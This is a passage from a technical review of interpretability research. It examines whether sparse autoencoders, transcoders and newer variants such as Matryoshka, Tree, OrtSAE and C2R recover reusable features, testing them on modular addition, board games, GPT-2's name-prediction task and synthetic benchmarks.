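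$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

An MLP with ReLUs can compute absolute values easily, whereas the Clock needs to multiply two inputs. (In the trained networks, the combination of absolute values was more complicated than this two-term version.)

The midpoint is close to the centre when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. For 1 and 7, or for 2 and 8, it is exactly at the centre, so the network can't tell the pairs apart although their sums differ. This leaves a trace in the scores:

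$$\text{Clock: } \cos w_k(a+b-c) \qquad \text{Pizza: } |\cos \tfrac{1}{2}w_k(a-b)|\,\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

Zhong and colleagues took a network with constant attention and reduced its embedding to a single circle. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, so the circles partly compensate for the values of $a-b$ at which others work poorly. A standard transformer, whose scores for the correct answer did not depend on $a-b$ in this way, kept 100% accuracy with three circles.

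### What a dictionary would have to contain

For the Clock, it seems that a dictionary for the MLP's activations should have twenty latents. Each of the ten waves needs two, one for its positive values and one for its negative values, because a latent can't subtract its direction.

A sparsity penalty favours a dictionary with one latent per sum over one with latents for the waves. Suppose the activations contain only the ten waves, at equal strength and in perpendicular directions. There are then 113 different activations, one for each sum. The twenty wave latents reconstruct them with about ten active at a time and an average total activation of 6.4. A dictionary with one latent per sum needs one active latent at a time, with an activation of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. The encoder can pick out the right latent with a threshold, since the dot product of two activations is 5 if their sums are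 equal and at most 2.6 otherwise.

We should therefore expect an SAE with enough latents to learn one for "the sum is 59" and one for each of the other 112 possible sums. The labels would be correct, and they would show that the network has computed the sum by this point. But they would not show the circles or how the network computed the sum, and the same labels would fit a network that had memorised all its answers. The table with a latent for each pair of numbers has a more severe form of the same problem.

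The real activations of most neurons that Nanda and colleagues examined also contain products of waves that don't depend on $a+b$ alone. When they removed these products, the loss fell by 77%, so the network works better without them, but an SAE still has to reconstruct them.

Labelling latents is easier in modular addition than in language. There are few enough inputs that researchers can record a latent's activation on every pair $(a, b)$ and break the result down into waves. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) labels the features of a modular-addition transformer this way, although it finds them without an SAE.

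A single number can then measure how well a feature matches the sum. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) defines the "Fourier fraction" of a network's hidden features as the share of their variation that depends only on $a+b$. For one feature $f$, this is

$$A(f) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid a+b]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

The numerator averages the feature over all pairs with the same sum and measures how much these averages differ between sums. The paper uses the measure to follow a network during training, but it also works for judging a dictionary's contents. These are the values for some idealised cases.

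| Feature | Fourier fraction |
|---|---|
| Clock wave, $\cos w_k(a+b)$ | 1 |
| "The sum is 59" | 1 |
| Pizza wave, $\lvert\cos \tfrac{1}{2}w_k(a-b)\rvert\cos w_k(a+b)$ | 0.81 |
| "17 and 42" | 0.009 |
| "The first number is 17" | 0 |

The measure easily separates latents for the sum from latents for single pairs, and even distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza. It doesn't distinguish a wave from a list of sums, because both depend only on $a+b$. A good latent for only one input also scores zero, so the measure has to be used with the right variable at the right point in the network.

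Few published studies seem to train SAEs or transcoders on the modular-addition network and match their latents to its waves. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) comes closest. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs several layers at once from one set of latents. The researchers added a penalty that pushes each neuron to get its input mostly from a single latent. On a small language model trained on children's stories, the penalty could raise the strongest latent's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 92% while increasing reconstruction loss by only 25%. On the modular-addition network, reconstruction broke down once the share passed 60%.

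Their explanation is that each neuron needs both a sine and a cosine, so no single latent can supply its input. This fits the Fourier account, but it would also fit a dictionary whose latents didn't represent waves. If one latent stood for "the first number is 17" and another for "the second number is 42", each neuron would still need input from two latents. The experiment shows that the latents have to interact, but not what they stand for.

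### Board positions and grammars

Games are useful here because their rules define the variables. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) reports that Karvonen and others used a board-game model to compare SAE latents with supervised features for single components of the board's state and for simple strategic configurations.

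In chess, for example, "a white knight on f3" is one of $64 \times 12 = 768$ facts about single squares, which together are enough to describe where every piece stands. A dictionary of whole positions could never be large enough. A latent for a strategic configuration, such as a threat, combines several of these facts, and a network that plays well may represent the threat as a unit because it determines the next move. So a latent that doesn't match a fact about a single square could be a fault of the dictionary or a real feature of the network, and we can't tell which from the rules of chess.

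Menon and others trained SAEs on transformers that had learned formal languages, in which a grammar defines the variables. For nested brackets, the obvious variables are the depth and the type of the bracket to close. A dictionary can cover ten depths and twenty types with 30 reusable latents, one for each depth and each type, but it needs 200 if each combination has its own.

Makelov and colleagues worry that when a test takes its variables from human concepts, those concepts may mean something to us without matching the network's computation. For instance, Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models probably kept whether the depth was odd or even but lost the depth itself, and a real network might take a similar shortcut.

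### One binary fact, ten latents

For their own test, Makelov and colleagues chose a task for which earlier researchers had traced the computation in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model predicts "Mary". Roughly, it detects which name occurs twice and where, stops certain attention heads from attending to that name, and copies the other one. This gives three variables: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which name comes first.

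They built a supervised dictionary with one vector for each value of each variable. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. An activation is approximately the overall average plus three of these vectors. Exchanging one vector for another usually changed the model's prediction as changing the sentence itself would, so the dictionary described the network well.

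The researchers then tested how close SAEs came to this by removing one latent and adding one, as they had with the supervised vectors. Standard SAEs did markedly worse, and those trained on general text did worse still. Two later designs, including TopK SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary when trained on sentences from the task itself. This result is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable, since the TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents, one for each variable, and nobody knows the corresponding number for ordinary text. In a further test on a small story model, using TopK SAEs trained on general text, exchanging up to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised vectors.

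A compound dictionary could cheat in this kind of test, which the researchers realised. The task uses 216 names, so reusable latents for all three variables would number $216 + 216 + 2 = 434$. One latent for each combination would take $216 \times 215 \times 2 = 92{,}880$. With such a dictionary, exchanging a single latent would make every edit perfectly, because it would overwrite everything at once. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. With $\hat{x}$ as the reconstruction and $b$ as the constant offset, the weight of latent $i$ is

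$$\frac{f_i\; d_i\cdot(\hat{x}-b)}{\|\hat{x}-b\|^2}$$

and the weights of all the active latents add up to 1. If the three variables contribute equally, in perpendicular directions, changing one of them should remove a third of the total. The compound dictionary would remove all of it.

None of the SAEs was large enough to list every combination, but in an attention head late in the network, they repeatedly split one variable, the order of the two names, over ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same name order. The sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them. Name order has only two values, so this feature splitting had no finer values to discover.

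The pieces were more alike than chance across training runs and across datasets, which suggests that overfitting is not the whole explanation. Like the artificial distribution described earlier, a toy model by Makelov and colleagues shows that splitting can lower the loss even when there is no finer structure to find. They don't call the splitting a failure, since a binary variable might not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. That seems right about the SAE's loss, but the splitting still loses information for someone who wants the algorithm, because the traced computation uses the order of the names as one signal.

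The SAEs mostly missed another variable, the repeated name. The same attention head represents both this name and the answer, and erasing either had a similar effect on the output. With the best settings, 85% of the names had a recognisable latent for their role as the answer, but only 10% had one for their role as the repeated name. The vectors for the answer were slightly longer, and after they were shortened, the SAEs found more latents for the repeated name. The SAEs therefore seem to have mainly captured the variable that contributed more to the activations, although the network used both.

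### Recovery and reconstruction on synthetic data

Larger synthetic datasets allow the same comparison for thousands of features. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. Three modern types of SAE explained between 67% and 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. These scores would look respectable for a language model, so they are poor evidence that a dictionary has found the right features.

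The test may be too hard, however. The formula of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, again with its unknown constant set to one, implies that a nonlinear decoder needs at least about 100 dimensions to tell apart 20 active features out of 3,200, and the data have exactly 100. Still, not every version of the task was too hard, since a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the features in one of them.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a more realistic standard test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, though the same formula requires only about 210 dimensions. Some features are common but most are rare, some tend to occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a child can be active only when its parent is. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, on the assumption that dictionaries for language models are also always too small.

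No SAE recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. SAEs that select latents one at a time, each based on what the previous ones left over, showed the opposite pattern. They lowered their error by exploiting accidental overlap between directions, without learning the features. Ranking SAEs by reconstruction would therefore put them above Matryoshka SAEs, which matched the true features better.

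The benchmark's recovery scores can be misleading when a dictionary contains compounds. One score pairs each latent with at most one true feature and averages the cosine similarities. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary of nine colour-shape compounds would score 0.71, which looks like partial success even though no latent is correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also measure uniqueness, the number of different features that appear as some latent's best match, divided by the number of latents. The nine compounds can match at most six features, so their uniqueness is at most 0.67. Neither score by itself would distinguish compounds from latents that are merely inaccurate, but expressing each latent as a sparse sum of true features would.

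### What a compositionality score should measure

These tests suggest that a score for compositional dictionaries would need three measurements for each value of a known variable, such as "the answer comes first". Given the smallest group of latents that together detect the value, the measurements are how accurately the group detects it, how many latents the group contains, and in what share of contexts each of those latents fires when the value is present. In the sentences about Mary and John, a context is one of $216 \times 215 = 46{,}440$ pairs of names.

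| Idealised dictionary | Accuracy of the group (F1) | Contexts covered by each latent | Latents in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per value | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Word order split evenly over ten latents | 1 | 10% | 10 |
| One latent per combination | 1 | 1 in 46,440 | 46,440 |

Of the three measures, only accuracy resembles an ordinary label score, and it is the same in every row. The other two provide the information about composition. They usually change together, but absorption makes them diverge. For example, one latent for "starts with S" may cover 95% of cases while dozens of others share the rest. An average over the whole group would then be very poor, even though a reader could account for most cases with that one latent, so it is better to report how coverage is distributed across the latents.

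Some contexts should be new to the dictionary, for the reasons given in the previous section. The score should also include interventions like those of Makelov and colleagues, because a group of latents can detect a variable perfectly even if the network never uses that variable. These interventions should limit how much of the activation an edit may replace.

If the variable is continuous, such as a position on a circle, the test should compare the number of latents with the number of dimensions, since even an accurate latent for "the sum is 59" covers only one of 113 points. The result therefore depends on how someone states the algorithm. A dictionary with one latent per sum is perfect if the variable is "the sum", but wasteful if it is "the angle on five circles". Only the second description matches the steps that Nanda and colleagues found, which is a reason to get the variables from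 the network rather than from the task.

Researchers should test such a score on dictionaries of known quality before trusting it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) sets up this kind of comparison for existing scores, using a perfect dictionary made from the true features, two SAEs with random weights, and one SAE with its decoder directions shuffled. For compositionality, the most useful addition would be a dictionary made entirely of compounds, with perfect labels and perfect reconstruction, because a score that measures compositionality should not rank it near the top.

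### The task does not fix the algorithm

Someone who knew only that a network adds modulo 59 might look for the Clock algorithm in its dictionary and wrongly conclude that the SAE had failed, when the network was using a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that wider networks and networks with weaker attention tended to use the Pizza algorithm, and that some networks probably mix the two. Many networks used neither. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% of those with four had circular embeddings. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those algorithms for later work.

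Even networks that use waves differ in the variables they use. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), networks with one MLP layer and no attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers (about 56 for addition modulo 113), and one-layer transformers use far fewer. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) compared one transformer with two MLPs on addition modulo 97. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the energy in the transformer's embeddings and about 75% in the MLPs'. A correct dictionary for one of these networks would be wrong for another, so researchers have to establish the algorithm separately for each network. That takes a lot of manual work, as Nanda and colleagues say of their own analysis.

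It is also unclear how far results from small networks carry over to language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a lower bound. Its activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is persuasive as long as the synthetic data aren't harder than real activations in some other way, as Korznikov and colleagues' data might be. Even then, an SAE that passed could still fail on curves, or on compounds that the network itself uses, because the benchmark contains neither.

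There is some evidence that the benchmark resembles language models, since Matryoshka SAEs also do well on those despite poor reconstruction. The waves also appear outside toy networks, as the helices in GPT-J show. But the modular-addition network has 512 neurons for a single task, while a language model has to fit addition in alongside its other tasks. Researchers have also not yet isolated how GPT-J combines its two helices, so nobody can check a dictionary for GPT-J against that step, which matters most.

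## Training methods meant to recover reusable features

The SAE's loss encourages compound, split and absorbing latents, so researchers have tried to remove this incentive by changing the loss or the architecture. Most of these methods target absorption and reduce it a lot. Few of the papers test whether the latents also work on held-out combinations or match the variables of a known algorithm.

The usual baseline is the BatchTopK SAE. It works like a TopK SAE but keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others.

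### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, one inside another, like Russian dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train the first 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes, the loss is

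$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| x - b - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|_2^2$$

plus a small term that revives latents that never fire.

A latent has the same activation in every dictionary that contains it, which protects general latents from absorption. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions $p$ and $c$, and the smaller dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent stays off on "short", the smaller dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires, only $c$ is missing and the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss whenever "short" occurs, while with a coefficient of 0.1 it reduces the L1 penalty by only about 0.06.

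Nesting can also discourage compound latents. With three colours and three shapes, six latents that each represent one colour or one shape reconstruct all nine combinations, whereas six compound latents cover only six. If the smaller dictionary has room for six latents, training should favour the separate ones, which leave nothing for the latents added later to reconstruct.

But this protection depends on the sizes of the smaller dictionaries, and no choice suits every group of features. A dictionary that is too small tends to mix correlated features, the hedging described earlier. Suppose the parent feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. For a single latent without biases, the best direction contains about 0.24 units of $c$ for every unit of $p$. The larger dictionaries penalise this mixture on inputs where the parent occurs alone, so training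 produces a compromise.

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on synthetic data with a known tree of features. It recovered the features with little overlap, while in a standard SAE the parent latents stopped firing when their children fired. They saw the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories. In a standard dictionary of 1,000 latents, the latent for female words did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent that fired on all female words.

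On Gemma-2-2b, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, and BatchTopK needed three. The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less variance (70% against 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss recovered some of the lost accuracy but increased absorption.

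They also tested SAEs on a chess model, measuring how well the latents matched predefined facts about the board and whether the latents contained enough information to reconstruct the board. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as other types at an L0 below 150 and somewhat worse above it. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model has only 512 dimensions and consider large language models more relevant. The model's small size may explain the decline at high L0, but not the lack of an advantage at low L0. Better evidence that nesting recovers real features comes from synthetic data, including the benchmark described in the previous section, where Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best.

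*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nesting also doesn't ensure that a second training run, or one with a different L0, produces the same latents.

### An explicit tree

In a Matryoshka SAE, nothing specifies which latents are children of which. The Tree SAE, from Cao and colleagues, assigns each latent a parent and lets it fire only when that parent fires:

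$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if the parent of } i \text{ is active} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Latents at the top level have no parent, so they can fire freely. Training requires the top level to reconstruct the activation alone, then the top two levels together, and so on. It also periodically moves latents that have stopped firing to parents whose inputs still have a large error.

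The rule prevents full absorption between a parent and its assigned child, but it still allows partial absorption, because a parent with an activation of 0.01 counts as active. The separate reconstruction at each level has to discourage partial absorption.

Cao and colleagues trained Tree SAEs with about 24,600 latents on GPT-2 small. Absorption and splitting were about as low as in Matryoshka SAEs, and the Tree SAEs reconstructed activations better than both Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. They also checked whether the decoder directions of a parent latent and its child were both among the five most similar to a linear probe for the child's concept. Tree SAEs had many more such pairs than other SAEs. This mostly confirms that training achieved its aim, because the loss pushes both directions towards the child's concept. They didn't test held-out combinations or a known algorithm. They list having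 many latents that never fire as a limitation, although reassigning latents reduced the number to almost zero in one run.

A tree suits "short" and "starts with S" better than it suits colours and shapes. A blue square is both blue and square, but a latent can have only one parent. If the tree has three colour latents, each with its own three shape latents, it needs 12 latents, and "square" appears in three places. If colours and shapes are all at the top level, only six latents are needed. Both versions have two active latents per input, so L0 gives no reason to prefer either.

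Cao and colleagues found that latents with the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, and took this as a sign that they represent different aspects of the parent. The 12-latent version would also pass this test, because the three shapes under "blue" never occur together.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes an earlier two-level design. It trains the top level to reconstruct activations by itself, so that its latents do more than switch on lower ones. It also adds a penalty that pushes each top-level latent's encoder direction to be perpendicular to the other latents' decoder directions. The researchers hoped this penalty would encourage compositionality, but the benefit they report is that fewer latents go unused.

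*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) instead uses matching pursuit, which selects latents one at a time, to try to separate a parent feature from its children. Some of the SAEs in the synthetic benchmark also select latents this way. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, this method gave the best reconstruction but did worse than an ordinary TopK SAE on absorption, splitting and composition.

### Penalties on overlapping latents

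If "short" has absorbed the direction for "starts with S", the two latents' decoder directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.71, although the underlying features are perpendicular. A compound latent for "red square" similarly overlaps with "red" and with "square". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, therefore add a penalty on overlap between decoder directions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{j \ne i}\, \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

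The penalty for each latent depends only on its closest neighbour. Comparing every pair of the 65,536 latents would be slow, so each update shuffles them into eight groups and compares latents only within a group. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) instead penalises the squared overlap of every pair.

On Gemma-2-2b, OrtSAE reduced absorption by about half or more compared with BatchTopK, with only a small loss of reconstruction accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues also decomposed a BatchTopK latent that fired only on the token "Queen". Its direction was close to the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for "Queen" and one for royal titles. They selected examples that decomposed well, so this example doesn't show how common such latents are.

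They also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents had no counterpart in the BatchTopK dictionary with a cosine similarity of at least 0.2, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents had no such counterpart in OrtSAE's. The unmatched OrtSAE latents could represent features that BatchTopK missed, but the penalty also pushes latents away from directions that several related features may share. If the network represents Einstein and other physicists in similar directions, for example, perpendicular latents would describe it less accurately.

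Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, argue that absorption is a problem of consistency between inputs, which a penalty on each input separately can't detect. Let $z_i$ be the list of latent $i$'s activations over a batch, $j$ the latent with the most similar decoder direction, and $\rho_i$ their cosine similarity (or zero if it is negative). Their penalty is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i^2\,\big(\|z_i\|_2 + \|z_j\|_2\big)$$

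Suppose the parent occurs alone on 80 inputs and with the child on 20, always at strength 1. The sum of activations is 120 for separate latents and 108 after absorption, so the L1 penalty favours absorption. The lengths of the lists give the opposite ranking:

$$\text{separate: } \sqrt{100} + \sqrt{20} \approx 14.5 \qquad \text{absorbed: } \sqrt{80} + \sqrt{40} \approx 15.3$$

The sum is lowest in between. If the child latent absorbs a third of the parent's direction on the shared inputs, the sum falls to about 14.1, so the lengths alone would favour partial absorption. Jin and colleagues state their guarantee only for absorption beyond this minimum, and 88% of the absorbing pairs they checked met that condition. In the example, multiplying by $\rho_i^2$ solves the problem because the factor is zero when the directions are perpendicular. Much of the protection may therefore come from penalising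 overlap, as OrtSAE does, rather than from consistency between inputs.

### What the composition score measures

Researchers usually evaluate compounds with a "composition" score, the average of each latent's highest cosine similarity with any other latent:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j \ne i}\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Lower scores are supposed to be better, and the score detects some compound dictionaries. Six perpendicular latents for three colours and three shapes score 0, while the nine colour-shape compounds score 0.5, because each shares a colour or a shape with others. A dictionary of all four-digit codes scores 0.75, because each code has neighbours that differ in only one digit.

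But a low score doesn't show that latents are reusable. If red occurs only with circles, blue only with squares and green only with triangles, the three compounds are perpendicular and score 0. A dictionary of 65,536 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, with no learned features, scores about 0.09, which is better than BatchTopK SAEs (about 0.33) and Matryoshka SAEs (about 0.19). Korznikov and colleagues count it as a success that OrtSAE comes close to the score of a randomly initialised dictionary.

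A high similarity score isn't always a fault. Each of the twelve latents for the time of day had a similarity of 0.87 to its neighbours because the network stored time on a circle.

OrtSAE and C²R also penalise this quantity directly during training, so their low scores mainly show that the penalty worked. Jin and colleagues tested a variant of C²R that penalised all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours. Absorption fell from 0.059 to 0.026, but the composition score rose from 0.10 to 0.57, well above the baseline's 0.33.

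Some papers use "composition rate" for the share of variance in the decoder directions that a meta-SAE can explain. This measure does not involve the network's later computation, so it cannot show that the latents match the network's variables.

### The reported scores

The table gives scores for dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2b, except where marked. Lower scores are better, except for reconstruction. "Splitting" is the average number of latents needed per first letter.

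| Test | SAE | Absorption | Splitting | Composition (cosine) | Composition (meta-SAE) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues, layer 12, L0 40 | BatchTopK | 0.49 | 3 | n/a | 0.55* | 72% of variance |
| | Matryoshka | 0.05 | 1 | n/a | 0.42* | 70% of variance |
| Korznikov and colleagues, layer 20, L0 70 | BatchTopK | 0.220 | n/a | 0.354 | 0.490 | 84.3% of variance |
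| | Matryoshka | 0.015 | n/a | 0.148 | 0.349 | 81.1% of variance |
| | OrtSAE | 0.095 | n/a | 0.112 | 0.340 | 83.6% of variance |
| Jin and colleagues, layer 12, L0 100, five runs | BatchTopK | 0.191 | 1.10 | 0.333 | n/a | 0.9621† |
| | Matryoshka | 0.036 | 1.07 | 0.187 | n/a | 0.9597† |
| | OrtSAE | 0.082 | 1.06 | 0.104 | n/a | 0.9615† |
| | C²R | 0.066 | 1.04 | 0.099 | n/a | 0.9628† |

\* These results come from separate dictionaries of 36,864 latents, with an L0 of about 30.
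† This score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces its activations (1 is perfect). It can't be compared with the share of variance.

Only rows from the same test are comparable, because the layer, L0 and training text differ between tests. For BatchTopK at layer 12, the absorption rate is 0.49 in one test and 0.19 in another. The rate also depends on the model. On Qwen3-8B, Jin and colleagues measured a rate below 0.01 even for BatchTopK. The table leaves out Tree SAEs because Cao and colleagues published those scores only as graphs, for a different model and a smaller dictionary.

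Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest absorption in all three tests but also the least accurate reconstruction. OrtSAE and C²R lose less accuracy and add little training time. Their absorption differs only slightly, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. In Jin and colleagues' test, 4.6% of OrtSAE's latents went unused, compared with 0.9% for C²R and about 0.1% for the other types.

Label scores barely reflected these differences. Over the same five runs, the average label score was 0.931 for BatchTopK, Matryoshka and C²R, and 0.930 for OrtSAE, although BatchTopK had about five times as much absorption as Matryoshka. The highest label score in the study, 0.987, came from a variant of C²R that penalised pairs of latents regardless of how similar their directions were. That variant also had the worst reconstruction of those tested.

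Neither the OrtSAE study nor the C²R study holds out certain combinations during training or compares latents with the variables of a known algorithm. Both include a related test called RAVEL, in which researchers try to change one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing another, such as its language, which requires latents that separate the two. OrtSAE, Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs did about equally well in the OrtSAE study, and C²R did about as well as its baseline in the C²R study. Reducing absorption and overlap therefore didn't make this kind of edit noticeably easier.

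The new methods also did better on another intervention test. Researchers train a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all nurses are women, and then try to remove its reliance on gender by switching off latents. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, BatchTopK scored 0.035, OrtSAE 0.086, C²R 0.105 and Matryoshka 0.117. This is decent evidence that the new methods isolate some concepts better. However, only the classifier's training data leave out unusual combinations such as male nurses, so this isn't a held-out test of the dictionary.

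### Supervised dictionaries for unseen combinations

*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* instead chooses the dictionary's concepts in advance, for the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 3.5. The researchers listed concepts such as blond hair, blue eyes and being on horseback, then wrote about 1,500 prompts that combined them. Each concept has a block of ten numbers, which are zero for prompts without the concept and have the same learned values in every prompt that contains it. A decoder learns to turn these blocks into the vectors the image generator receives for each prompt.

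A concept's ten numbers never change, so they always add the same vector to the output. The model is therefore an ordinary linear regression on a list of which concepts are present. It can't learn a separate latent for "blond hair and blue eyes" unless someone adds that combination to the list.

The researchers tested this method on combinations they had kept out of the training prompts. For example, in settings where no training prompt combined blond hair with blue eyes, they took descriptions of characters with brown hair and blue eyes and replaced the brown-hair vector with the blond-hair one. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair had changed correctly in all of them.

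This shows that hair colour adds to the prompt vectors in a regular way. The researchers acknowledge that the task may be easy and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the image. The text encoder that produced the vectors was presumably trained on many descriptions of people with blond hair and blue eyes, so the combination was new only to the dictionary.

A supervised dictionary can also be compositional without matching the network. Checking whether the network treats some combination as a unit could be done with reconstruction error on the held-out prompts, but not by looking at hair colour in the images. The approach is most useful for testing variables that someone already suspects, since it can't discover concepts missing from the list.

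### Changing the unit of description

The methods above still describe a network as a sum of directions, which is awkward for operations such as rotating a circle. Two other approaches replace that form.

Anthropic's sparse mixtures of linear transforms, proposed in 2025, are an alternative to transcoders. A transcoder latent writes one fixed direction, while each unit of a mixture applies a matrix to the MLP's input:

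$$\hat{y} = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x$$

The first factor determines whether unit $t$ is active, and $U_t V_t$ is a low-rank matrix, so it uses only a few dimensions. In the earlier clock example, when the task is to add six hours, one unit could fire and rotate any starting time by a quarter turn. Covering every even number of hours would take 12 units, compared with the 144 entries needed with latents for two-hour intervals.

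Larger units can still form a lookup table. Suppose a network returns the absolute values of three numbers, each close to 1 or −1. A mixture could use two units per number, one for each sign, with three active at a time. Or it could use one unit for each of the eight sign patterns, with one active at a time. If the penalty on each active unit grows with the size of its matrix, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, the second arrangement lowers the total penalty from 3 to $\sqrt{3}$, the same reduction that compound latents receive in an SAE. If the units switch on and off, the second arrangement also has the correct Jacobian for each pattern, so Jacobian matching wouldn't reveal the lookup table. Holding out some sign patterns would reveal it, because the mixture would have no units for them.

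Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights instead of its activations. In the version that Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey published in 2025, each weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece reads one direction and writes another. The method estimates which pieces matter for each input. Training then switches off random amounts of the others and requires the network's output to stay nearly the same. A penalty keeps the number of important pieces low.

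The pieces must add up to the network's own weights, and no weight in the XOR network connects the inputs directly to the output. The pieces therefore can't skip a step the way the cross-layer transcoder did on that network.

The pieces are also linear, which rules out some lists that an SAE could learn. In the modular-addition network, an SAE latent for "the sum is 59" can ignore neighbouring sums by using a threshold, which a piece of the output matrix doesn't have. If the activations contain only the ten waves, 113 pieces can't each respond to one sum and ignore the other 112, because ten dimensions allow at most ten such pieces.

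The matrix that turns each number into a vector is different. If it is split into one piece per number, only one piece matters for each number in the input, whereas nearly all the pieces would matter every time if it were split into waves. The sparsity penalty would therefore favour the split by number. That split would be correct, since the matrix does store one vector per number, but it wouldn't show that the vectors are arranged in circles.

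Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew, which is a more direct test than absorption or composition scores. Later work on a language model found the plateau described earlier in the number of components. But training takes a lot of compute because the method has to run the network with many different pieces switched off, while an SAE needs only the activations from one layer. Since each piece belongs to a single matrix, someone still has to work out which pieces together carry out an operation that spans several matrices.
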